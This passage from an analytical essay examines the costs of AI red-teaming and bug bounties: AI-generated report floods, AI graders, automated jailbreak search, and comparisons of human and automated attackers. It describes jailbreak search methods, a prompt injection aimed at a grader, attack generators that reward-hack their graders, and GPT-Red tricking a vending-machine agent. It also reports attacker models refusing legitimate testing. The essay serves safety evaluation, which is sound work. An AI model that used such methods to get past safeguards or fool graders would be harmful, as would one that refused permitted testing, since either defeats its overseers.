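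The cap soon blocked at least one serious report. Bynario, an Italian startup, had used ChatGPT to find a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but Apple wasn't accepting any more reports from the startup. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* quotes the chief executive's estimate that the flaw would fetch $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. He has an obvious interest in a high figure, but even a much less valuable flaw would be worth more than the time Apple saved by not reading the report.

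Google tried stricter rules before it stopped taking reports. In March 2026 it said that the bounty for its open-source software was receiving large numbers of AI-written reports. Keverenge (2026) explains in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that some described made-up ways to trigger a flaw, while others found real mistakes in code that could never run. Google began to demand stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying rewards for certain less important flaws. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Markovic (2026) adds in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google has promised an update in early 2027.

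### Getting hunters to check their own reports

A developer wants hunters to check their reports more without driving the good hunters away. Laszka and colleagues compared three policies in their example. The company's gain rose by as much as 70% when it accepted reports only from hunters with a high enough share of valid ones, 69% when it charged hunters for each invalid report, and 55% when it limited the number of reports. When they added a second group of hunters who were worse at checking, the best improvements fell to 31% for requiring a high share of valid reports, 52% for charging, and 13% for limiting reports. Charging did best with the mixed group because each hunter could do as much checking as was worthwhile for them. Limiting reports was the easiest policy to get wrong, and a badly chosen limit left the company worse off than having no policy.

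These percentages come from assumed values, so only the general pattern is useful. Laszka and colleagues also found that no policy helped when the bounty was too low, because hunters won't do extra work for very little money. GitHub now requires more checking in its public programme and pays less for it, which could keep out good reports as well as bad ones.

A deposit is one way to charge for invalid reports. Suppose a developer takes $150 with each report, the same as its cost of checking, and returns the money unless the report is invalid. The deposit then covers the cost of checking each invalid report. A hunter with a chance q of being right will on average gain from reporting only if q is more than 150/(b + 150), where b is again the bounty. That threshold is 23% for a $500 bounty but only 1.5% for a $10,000 one, so hunters can still profit from sending in reports that are unlikely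 to be valid when the bounty is large. The developer should return the deposit for duplicates too, since a hunter usually can't know that someone else reported the flaw first.

Cantina already takes deposits, but Stenberg rejected the idea for curl. He expected trouble with international payments and refunds, and thought a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws. A deposit also gives the developer a reason to call reports invalid, so it would be better for someone else to settle disputes.

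Caps on reports are simpler to run, but they restrict the most productive hunters most. A limit that affects no one else could stop one of them from reporting a dozen real flaws. A developer could instead limit only the number of unchecked reports per hunter, and raise that limit each time a report proves valid. Hunters should also be able to exceed the limit for an urgent report, perhaps by paying a refundable deposit.

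Reputation rules seem to work better, though much of the evidence comes from the platforms that sell them. According to HackerOne, the share of invalid reports fell from 54% to around 25% after the platform let companies require a good record and limit how often hunters could report. Curl used HackerOne, and Stenberg found its reputation system and settings insufficient in 2025. A person with a bad record may also be able to open a new account and use GitHub's four initial reports to send more junk.

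In Bugcrowd's early figures, invitation-only programmes had a somewhat smaller share of invalid reports than public ones (26% compared with 35%) and twice the share of useful reports (36% compared with 18%). Duplicates and other rejected reports must therefore have made up a smaller share too. If checking each report costs $150, a finding in an invitation-only programme would need to be worth $417 more than its bounty to cover this, half the amount needed in a public one. Some of the difference may be due to the companies that chose invitation-only programmes rather than the invitations.

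GitHub now requires a working demonstration of every flaw. This helps because hunters have to test a finding to produce the demonstration, and engineers can often reject a false report by running it. Unlike a rule based on reputation, this requirement also lets newcomers take part. But Google's experience suggests that demanding more proof may not be enough when people can generate reports automatically, because someone still has to check whether the proof is missing or demonstrates something harmless.

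All of these remedies take hunters' time away from searching. In an extension of their model, Zhou and Hui show that penalising bad reports can therefore leave a company worse off. This happens when the company relies heavily on hunters because it is poor at finding flaws itself, and when bad reports are rare or cheap to handle. Software that makes reports cheaper to check avoids this drawback, provided it doesn't cost too much. The model doesn't distinguish duplicates from invalid reports, though, and more careful checking does little to prevent duplicates.

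### When software can grade model failures

Model failures can be easier to check than software flaws, because a developer can run the hunter's prompt on its own copy of the model. Rerunning the prompt also catches made-up evidence, like the invented answer that the Zindi contest accepted. If software can tell whether the attack worked, the cost of checking a report may fall from $150 to a few cents. Checking the 370,724 submissions to Microsoft's email contest by hand, at $150 each, would have cost about $55.6 million.

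Software can judge such an attack reliably because the agent either sent the forbidden message or didn't. It can also reliably check whether a reply contains a secret phrase the developer planted. Judging whether a reply would really help a person do harm is much harder. A developer would probably give this job to another AI model, which will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose a developer gets 1,000 reports, of which 50 are valid and new. An AI grader passes 90% of those 50 and mistakenly passes 10% of the other 950. Staff then read 140 reports instead of 1,000, and 45 of them are valid and new, but the developer never sees the five that the grader wrongly rejected. The error rates are invented, and the calculation ignores the cost of running the grader.

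| Value of a finding minus its bounty | Gain if staff read all 1,000 reports | Gain if staff read only the 140 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$125,000 | $1,500 |
| $10,000 | $350,000 | $429,000 |
| $50,000 | $2,350,000 | $2,229,000 |

The grader makes a programme for minor failures worth running, but it does harm when findings are very valuable, because the five findings it misses are then worth more than the staff time it saves. With these error rates, reviewing reports with or without the grader is equally worthwhile when a finding is worth $25,800 more than its bounty. For the most dangerous failures, the grader would be better used only to decide which reports staff read first.

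Graders are likely to make certain mistakes repeatedly. One that looks mainly for refusals will count a reply as a real failure if it sounds helpful but is wrong, such as made-up instructions for picking a lock. It may miss a real failure if the answer is in a cipher or spread over several messages. A grader built from the model it is testing may also misclassify a harmful request as harmless because of the same trick that worked on the model.

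AI tools can also overstate how serious a finding is. Stenberg reported on daniel.haxx.se that his team reviewed 45 AI findings about curl and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, five to be vulnerabilities, and four not to be bugs at all. Most of the findings therefore described real bugs but overstated their severity. An AI grader with the same tendency would be fairly good at confirming that a model misbehaved but poor at deciding how much to pay for the report.

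Hunters will also learn what the grader accepts. If the grader reads the model's reply, a hunter can try to get the model to include a sentence telling the grader that the attack succeeded, which is itself a prompt injection. Once that works, an AI tool can produce hundreds of similar reports overnight. A developer should therefore have a person check the first report of each new technique before paying, and let hunters appeal to a person when the grader rejects their reports, as Gray Swan did in its 2025 contest.

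Checking whether a failure is new will probably remain expensive for longer. Zhou and Hui cite research from 2020 in which software identified duplicate bug reports with up to 98% accuracy, mainly from their wording. Such software would probably miss two jailbreaks that use the same trick in different words. A grader that spots failures well but duplicates poorly could approve several bounties for one technique.

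## Estimating what automated search will cost

A developer can also run its own automated search for failures. Each attempt costs very little, but a new finding may take thousands of attempts, and many findings will be duplicates.

Most automated searches have four parts. A generator writes the attempts, the target model answers them, and a grader, often another AI model, decides whether each answer counts as a failure. A loop passes the results back to the generator so later attempts build on what worked.

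Some searches skip the loop and work through a long list of prepared attempts. Others use the loop to retrain the generator by reinforcement learning, which rewards each success so that the generator makes similar attempts more often.

### Fixed costs, running costs and human work

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* divides up the cost of fuzzing, an automated search for software flaws that feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. There is a one-time cost for setting up the search, a cost for each attempt, and a cost for handling each bug. The same division works for model failures:

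total cost = C + xN + yB

Here C is the cost of building or training the searcher, N is the number of attempts, x is the cost of each attempt, B is the number of replies the grader flags, and y is the cost of having someone read each flagged reply.

Suppose the searcher costs $50,000 to build, each attempt costs five cents, and reading a flagged reply costs $25 (these figures are invented). A search with 100,000 attempts costs $5,000 in computing. If the grader flags 500 replies, reading them costs another $12,500, which brings the first search to $67,500. Repeating it on the next model costs only $17,500 if the searcher still works. A developer that releases models often can spread the fixed cost over many searches, but it has to pay for the reading every time.

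People also have to choose what to search for. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used a language model to expand short goal descriptions into detailed instructions for their generator. For some goals, the instructions drifted so far from the original that the attacks no longer aimed at what the grader was checking, and the success rate was zero. A developer that didn't investigate the zero might have concluded that its model was safe.

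Reading the results of an automated search can take longer than running it. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a search in which one person typed in goals in plain language and an AI agent did the rest. In about three hours, the agent made 7,727 attempts on Meta's Llama Scout and produced 573 findings, 232 of which it rated critical. At five minutes each, reading all the findings would take about 48 hours. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the agent. Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, so a search of a current leading model could go much more slowly.

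### What FAR.AI's leaderboard measured

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts to see whether the models would help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive or cyber attacks. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in a domain. The headline cost of finding a universal jailbreak was $58 for Grok 4.5, the weakest model. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

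In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in over 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72.

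| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

These jailbreaks were universal in at least one of five domains (radiological and nuclear requests counted as one). Neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is wrong to describe the $58 as enough to get harmful information in every domain.

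The $58 is simply spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to someone who needs only one jailbreak and stops after finding it:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

The searcher tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half work. Otherwise, the searcher tries it on 95 more, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. Suppose that a tenth of combinations pass the first check, one in 50 is universal, and an attempt costs five cents. The average combination then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, so trying 50 combinations takes 875 attempts and costs about $44. Without the first check, the same 50 would take 5,150 attempts and cost about $258.

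By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 for chemical requests and $206 for cyber requests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. Skipping the first check would raise the cost of the $102 jailbreak to $719. The announcement gave only $24 for cyber requests on Grok 4.5, presumably because that figure, like the $58, was a simple average. A developer comparing costs therefore needs to know how each was calculated.

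The cost estimates are also corrected upward when the successful combinations share most of their techniques. This correction is debatable for an attacker, who can use any of ten similar jailbreaks as easily as any of ten different ones. It makes more sense for a developer, who learns little from the other nine jailbreaks after seeing one of ten similar ones.

The $14,000 figure is a limit on what the test could detect. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 333 would. Timm and colleagues turned a limit of this kind into a minimum average cost of $14,200. They give the same figure wherever the random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't show which of these safeguards is strongest. The true average could be far higher, though a lucky searcher could succeed on the first day.

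FAR.AI calls its results a floor and warns that they don't certify any model as secure. It didn't try searches that adapt to the target's replies, which cost more but can work better against strong safeguards. It also didn't test agents or check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The dollar figures exclude the fixed cost of building FAR.AI's search tools. A developer would have to pay that cost or buy the tools, though it could run its own model for less than the public price FAR.AI paid.

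### Why each new failure costs more than the last

The cost of software fuzzing can rise quickly as a search continues. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that twice as many machines could find the same known flaws in half the time. But the number of machines needed to find additional flaws within a fixed time grew exponentially with the number of those flaws, so each new flaw might require doubling the number of machines.

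The study estimated how hundreds of machines would perform by rescaling the timing of its runs, not by running that many together. The rescaling assumed that extra machines could share everything they found without delay. By this calculation, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in five hours and 40 minutes. Real machines would do worse, so the true cost of new flaws is probably higher than the study suggests.

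The explanation is that some flaws are much rarer than others. If each attempt has a chance pᵢ of triggering flaw i, the average number of flaws found after n attempts is:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 triggers the most common flaw, one in 2,000 triggers the second most common, one in 4,000 triggers the third, and so on. Doubling the number of attempts makes each flaw as easy to find as the flaw ranked just above it was before, so it adds about one new flaw, whether the search doubles from 10,000 attempts to 20,000 or from one million to two million.

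If the first $10,000 of attempts finds ten flaws, the developer has to spend $20,000 in total to find 11 and $320,000 to find 15. The average cost is about $21,000 per flaw, but the marginal cost of the fifteenth is $160,000. A developer that used the average to budget for finding more flaws would run out of money very early.

The same formula can estimate how many flaws an attacker would find after the developer fixes every flaw its own search found. If the attacker independently runs the same kind of search and spends as much as the developer, they will find about one remaining flaw on average. If they spend a tenth as much, they will find about 0.14. These estimates assume that the fixes work and cause no new flaws, and that the attacker has no better method.

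Real programs can depart from this pattern. The fuzzer reached the same amount of Wireshark, a network analysis program, with 64 machines as with eight. With libxml2, which reads structured documents, progress sped up again late in a long search. Böhme and Falk also point out that their rule fails if only one flaw is left or all flaws are equally easy to find.

Repeated attempts with language models have diminishing returns too. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let a model try real software problems many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, an average gain of about five percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in repeated jailbreak attempts.

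The gains from more attempts slow down because the easy cases succeed early, leaving only the hard ones. Suppose a jailbreak has a 10% chance of working per attempt on half of a set of requests and a 0.1% chance on the other half. After 50 attempts per request, it will have worked on about 52% of them, including nearly all the easy ones. After 500 attempts, it will have worked on only about 70%. The exact curve is disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success in repeated jailbreak attempts doesn't follow a clean power law, so a small test doesn't reliably predict the result of a much larger one.

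The general pattern should apply to searches for model failures, because it requires only that some failures are much rarer than others. The rate of one flaw per doubling may not apply, because a searcher that learns from its successes can find rare failures more easily, and retraining the target can change the odds for every failure at once. The number of failures also depends on which ones the developer counts as separate.

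A developer can measure its own rate by running a small trial and counting the different kinds of failure found after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 attempts. If each doubling added about six new kinds, the developer could reasonably expect about six more from the next 8,000 attempts, but a forecast for a million attempts would be little better than a guess.

Improving the searcher may be better value than buying more computing. Security researchers told Böhme and Falk this about fuzzers, and FAR.AI's results support it. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, about 12 times the 6.3% rate for random ones. However, the expert mostly did well in the same domains where random search had succeeded. Timm and colleagues concluded that the expert had made attacks on known weak points more effective without finding different kinds of weakness.

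### Finding the same failure repeatedly

A generator that earns a reward for every success has little reason to try anything new once it finds an attack that works. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, measured this at OpenAI with models that are now old. They used software that turns each attack into a list of numbers, as in the study of the later Gray Swan contest, and compared the lists by cosine similarity. For lists a and b, this is:

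similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two attacks with nearly the same meaning have a similarity close to 1, and unrelated attacks usually have a much lower similarity. The researchers reported this as a diversity score that is higher when attacks are less alike. They also calculated a score for style after removing the part of each list that reflected the attack's goal, because otherwise requests for two different crimes would look diverse even if they used the same trick.

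| How the generator worked | Attack success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed one example, with no attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained only to succeed | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained to succeed and to differ from earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Trained on varied goals and to change style between attempts | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The success rates are shares of attempts. Training only for success produced attacks that were almost identical to one another. The method in the last row gave up some success for much more variety. The target produced some kind of unsafe reply in 79% of that method's attempts, but only about 3% achieved the particular goal given to the generator, which had largely learned to ignore its instructions.

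Diversity scores can also be misleading. Beutel and colleagues found that their generator could raise its score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. The attacks in the third row scored higher for diversity than those from training only for success, but they still looked fairly uniform to people.

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA published a more recent test in April 2026. They trained a small model to attack other models in pursuit of any goal described in ordinary language. Training raised its success rate from 34% to 85% of attempts on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on new kinds. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained models, as measured by the average cosine similarity between pairs of successful attacks with the same goal.

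They also tried adding a reward for diversity. Some training runs produced generators that were both more successful on new goals and more diverse, but others collapsed and produced very poor ones. A developer that trains its own searcher should therefore budget for several runs, since any one of them may produce nothing useful.

The estimate should also include the cost per kind of failure, because a search can have a low cost per success while relying on only a few techniques. Suppose two searches cost $1,000 each. The first produces 960 successes from two techniques, and the second produces 790 from eight. The first costs less per success ($1.04 compared with $1.27) but more per technique ($500 compared with $125). Someone would have to read a sample of the successes to count the techniques, since a similarity score can't do this reliably.

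### When the grader is wrong

An automated search makes so many attempts that even a good grader can produce more false findings than real ones. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 replies and compared the labels with the grader's decisions. After rechecking the disagreements, they found that the grader had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that weren't jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

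Suppose a search makes a million attempts, of which 1,000 succeed. With these error rates, the grader would flag about 764 of the successes and 23,000 of the failures, so about 97% of the flagged attempts would be false alarms. The problem is worst for well-protected models, because so few attempts on them succeed. In 200 labelled attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the grader flagged two replies, and both were false alarms.

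Trying each jailbreak on many requests removes most false alarms. If the grader's errors were independent, a combination that never worked would pass FAR.AI's first check in a given domain about once in 50,000 times.

This makes missed successes more of a problem, though. In biology, the grader missed 33% of the real jailbreaks. If its mistakes were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would appear to work on only 67% of them and fail the 75% test. Ten jailbreaks passed the biology test on the older Grok 4.3, so the mistakes can't have been spread that evenly, but the grader may still have missed some biological jailbreaks on the newer models. Stronger filters probably explain part of the result too, since the companies' systems blocked at least 80% of undisguised biological requests before the model could answer.

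The budget therefore has to include checking the grader. The 600 labelled replies included only 60 real biological jailbreaks, so the grader's true miss rate for such jailbreaks could be anywhere from 23% to 46%. A developer that cares most about one kind of failure should concentrate its labelling on that kind.

Training a generator against a grader can make these errors worse. The generator is rewarded whenever the grader records a success, even if the target did not fail, so it can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, as a bounty hunter might. This is called reward hacking. Padmakumar and colleagues saw more of it in early experiments, where they trained for a single goal with a fixed software check as the reward. They found no significant examples after they switched to varied goals and had a language model grade each reply against a detailed list of criteria. A developer could also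 check the successes with a second grader that was not used to train the generator.

Summary statistics can hide grading problems. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85% for their search of Llama Scout, but only 401 of its 674 attacks (59.5%) ended in a full jailbreak. They warn that automated graders can mistake a partial answer for a full one, and their software lets people correct the grades. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that the search used Moonshot AI's Kimi model as both attacker and grader. If Kimi was wrong about a topic, the same error could have affected both the attacks and the grades.

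### Attack models that refuse the work

A search can also miss failures because the attacking model refuses to look for them. Developers train most models to decline harmful requests, and a request to write a jailbreak can look harmful. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda told Help Net Security that his agent sometimes refused legitimate testing because the model behind it classified the goal as harmful. Leading models refused most often on the most sensitive subjects, including self-harm and weapons, so his team used Kimi.

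FAR.AI had similar trouble preparing its test. It used a jailbroken DeepSeek model to write harmful requests, then had three open-weight models rate them because commercial models often refused. Beutel and colleagues avoided the problem by starting with a model that had no safety training. This isn't always necessary, since Padmakumar and colleagues turned a model that had ordinary safety training into an effective attacker.

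A developer can make an unrestricted attacker from its own models, but it then has to keep that attacker secure. An outside tester may have to use a weaker model that won't refuse the work. In both cases, whoever runs the search should record the attacker's refusals separately from the target's. If the attacker refused to write 900 of 1,000 planned attempts about weapons and the other 100 failed, the developer has tested its safeguards only 100 times.

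## Comparing people and machines on the same targets

Automated attempts are cheap, but that helps little if they miss failures that people would find. Since early 2025, several groups have compared people and machines on the same targets. Their results seem to conflict, largely because they count success in different ways. For example, a machine can outperform almost every human participant and still do worse than the participants as a group.

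### Scripts and manual attempts on Crucible

Dreadnode, which makes the agent that searched Llama Scout, also runs a free training site called Crucible. In its language model challenges, users try to get past a model's safeguards, often to extract hidden text. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 of these challenges from February 2024 to March 2025.

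Each user's work on one challenge counted as a single case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they automated some or all of their attempts, compared with 47.6% of the cases in which they did everything by hand. Automation meant sending attempts from a program, but a person still chose the challenge and set up the program. This is therefore a comparison of people with scripts and people without them.

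The gap is hard to interpret because users chose their own method. Only about 5% of cases involved automation, and people who can write an attack program probably know more about security than the average visitor to a training site, and may be more determined. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions. Of all users, 41% never solved anything.

The researchers also had to infer from activity patterns who had used a program. They labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a statistical classifier and two language models to sort the rest. Someone who tried five prompts and left would therefore usually count as a manual failure, so part of the 22-point gap may come from comparing persistent people with people who gave up.

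The choice of challenge explains almost none of the gap, though. Based on the success rates Mulla and colleagues give for each challenge, manual users would have solved about 48% of the mix of challenges that people automated, almost exactly their actual success rate. The rest of the gap comes from some combination of the benefit of automation and the skill and persistence of the people who used it.

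Purely automated cases succeeded more often (76.9%) than mixed cases (63.1%), in which the same user worked both by hand and with a program. The mixed group probably includes more cases that had already proved difficult, so the gap doesn't show that manual work reduced success. A user whose first program solved the challenge had no reason to try anything by hand, while a user who failed by hand and then wrote a program was counted as mixed.

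The same problem affects the speed comparison. The median successful solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, but people who can solve a challenge in two minutes don't bother to write a program. Elsewhere the paper reports manual solutions were 5.2 times faster, while those medians give a ratio of about 7.7, so neither figure is reliable.

### One search against hundreds of people

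*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) compared people and an automated search on more equal terms. The researchers tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, for most of which the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. They used several automated methods and an online contest with more than 500 people. The contest and one of the automated methods shared 29 scenarios. In each, the attacker had to use prompt injection to hijack an AI agent doing a routine task.

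The automated search had a language model rewrite earlier attempts based on their scores, with up to 800 attempts per scenario.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the contest, counted together | 29 (100%) |
| Best person who tried all 29 | about 22 (75%) |
| One run of the automated search | 20 (69%) |

Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat the search by about two scenarios, a lead small enough that it could be luck, and the other two people did worse than the search.

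The comparison with the whole crowd is lopsided because it sets hundreds of people against one run of the search. Nasr and colleagues think the search would have done much better with several independent runs, since its results varied a lot between runs. Longer runs would probably have helped less, because progress usually stopped after 100 to 200 attempts.

Nobody reran the search on the nine scenarios it failed to break, so we don't know whether more runs would have broken them. Ten more runs would break about eight if each run had a 20% chance of breaking each scenario, but none if the search never produced the kind of idea those scenarios needed.

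The two sides also worked under different conditions. The contest hid the models' names and didn't tell people that a defence might be in place, whereas the search had access to some defences' ratings of how suspicious each attempt was. People could divide their effort as they liked, and the scoring and prizes rewarded short prompts, although prompt length doesn't count in the comparison. The contest paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge and gave entrants higher scores for shorter prompts, so someone who had already broken a scenario could gain more by shortening that attack than by attempting another scenario.

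The search succeeded least often against the strongest targets. On a larger set of 80 tasks, it broke Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence every time, usually within about 13 attempts. It succeeded on only 47% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini with a defence that marks which text the model should trust. The 69% may therefore not apply to developers with well-protected models.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

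The best evidence on cost comes from software flaws rather than model failures. In a penetration test, an organisation lets people try to break into its systems so it can fix the flaws they find. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) evaluated ten professionals and several AI agents on the same university network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received a flat $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

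The researchers, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan, built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. It has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other models and a separate step that checks findings before submitting them. The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours but counted only the first ten hours. They ranked all participants by a score that gave more points for severe flaws and for technically difficult ones.

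| | Place | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 1st | 13 | 100% | About $60 at usual rates |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 2nd | 9 | 82% | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 7th | 6 | 55% | $18 |

Lin and colleagues report both a second-place finish and a cost of $18 an hour in their summary, but these figures come from different versions of the system. The version that finished second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, cost about as much per hour as a professional.

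The second-placed agent cost less per flaw than the professionals. It cost $590 over ten hours, or about $66 per valid finding. The ten professionals together found 49 different flaws, at about $122 per flaw if they were paid $60 an hour, or $408 at the $2,000 each person actually received. These figures leave out supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Including one of those people at $60 an hour would raise the agent's cost to about $132 per valid finding.

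A developer that wanted 49 flaws also couldn't count on getting them by running the agent more often. The professionals made 69 valid reports, which covered 49 different flaws because 20 were repeats. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but only one or two people found most of the others. Ten runs of ARTEMIS would cost about $5,900. That would be a bargain if the runs' findings varied as much as those of ten people, but if every run found the same nine flaws, each flaw would cost about $656. The study ran each version once, so its results don't show which case is closer to the truth.

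The ranking is a little fragile. ARTEMIS would have come third by number of valid findings, since two professionals found 13 each. But the professional who came first had studied the network before receiving the equipment for the test, which the agents couldn't do.

The software connecting a model to its tools mattered as much as the model itself. GPT-5 beat half of the professionals when it worked through ARTEMIS, but only two of them when it worked through OpenAI's Codex, a general programming agent. Two other agents refused the task, and a third stalled before finding anything. Jones (2025) reports in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* that Codex stopped after 17 minutes, while ARTEMIS was still submitting flaws after eight and a half hours. Jones writes for Gray Swan, which sells automated red teaming, and he presents the results as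 a reason to buy it. The models all date from 2025, so today's agents would probably do better.

### How GPT-Red came to beat people by 84% to 13%

The most striking figures in favour of machines come from OpenAI, which took its human results from the later Gray Swan contest. In that contest, 464 people and no machines competed. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity.

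Attack success rates are much higher when counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked in 0.5% of attempts, but that people still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 8.5% of attempts and all 37 scenarios.

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI trained it against a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and finished their original task. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) say in *GPT-Red* that this training took about as much computing as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent main models.

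OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on a copy of the contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Most readers would take this to mean that the contestants had collectively broken GPT-5.1 in only 13% of scenarios.

That can't be right for the original contest. The organisers kept at most nine successful attacks for later use from each combination of model and scenario, and they kept 109 that had worked on GPT-5.1. Those 109 must have come from at least 13 scenarios. The contest had only 37 scenarios in its main rounds, so people broke GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of them. The true share was probably higher, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the last round and may not have faced all 37.

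The 13% appears to be an average over individual human attacks. Wallace and colleagues call it an average attack success rate, and say they removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had a model write a new one. On this reading, the comparison uses old human attacks rather than new attempts by people to break GPT-5.1.

Even as an average, 13% is surprisingly low. When the contest organisers reran successful attacks against the same models, the attacks on GPT models worked again at least half the time. OpenAI's human set may therefore have included failed attempts or attacks that people wrote for other models. OpenAI may also have run GPT-5.1 differently from the contest organisers, who had turned off its step-by-step reasoning. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives enough detail to confirm either explanation.

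GPT-Red also had an advantage over stored attacks because it could test a draft on GPT-5.1, revise it, and submit only the final version. In a fairer comparison by Wallace and colleagues, the ordinary GPT-5.5 model wrote one attack without testing it first and did about as well as the human average. When GPT-5.5 could test its drafts too, it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still.

One run of GPT-Red is far more likely to succeed than a typical stored human attack, but the figures don't show how it compares with the crowd. GPT-Red may well have done better than the crowd too, because GPT-5.1 received fewer attempts than any other model in the contest. Wallace and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it didn't consider. They don't say how much GPT-Red cost to train, so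 nobody outside OpenAI can work out the cost of each success.

GPT-Red has also worked outside the copied contest. After practising on a simulation, it got an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. No person tried the same thing for comparison. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that an automated method succeeded against safeguards that people had beaten only once in 3,700 hours of trying.

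### Counting the crowd or the individual

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose ten people each make 20 attempts on a scenario, and each person has a 30% chance of breaking it at least once, independently of the others. An automated search makes 400 attempts on the same scenario and has a 60% chance of breaking it at least once. Only the first success counts for each person and for the machine.

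| What the organisers count | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed, on average | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Chance that one person, or one run, succeeds | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that anyone succeeds | 97% | 60% |

The machine does twice as well as any one person on one of the three measures, but people do better on the other two. The machine could match people with four independent runs, which would also have about a 97% chance of at least one success.

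This is why the October 2025 study seems to favour people and the GPT-Red study seems to favour machines. The first counts a scenario as broken if any of several hundred people broke it. The second apparently averages over human attacks, including many that had little chance of working on that target. If OpenAI had also counted a scenario as broken when anyone broke it, its human figure would have been at least 35%. The human figure from Nasr and colleagues would have fallen well below 100% if they had reported the average person's result, and the automated search would probably have scored higher.

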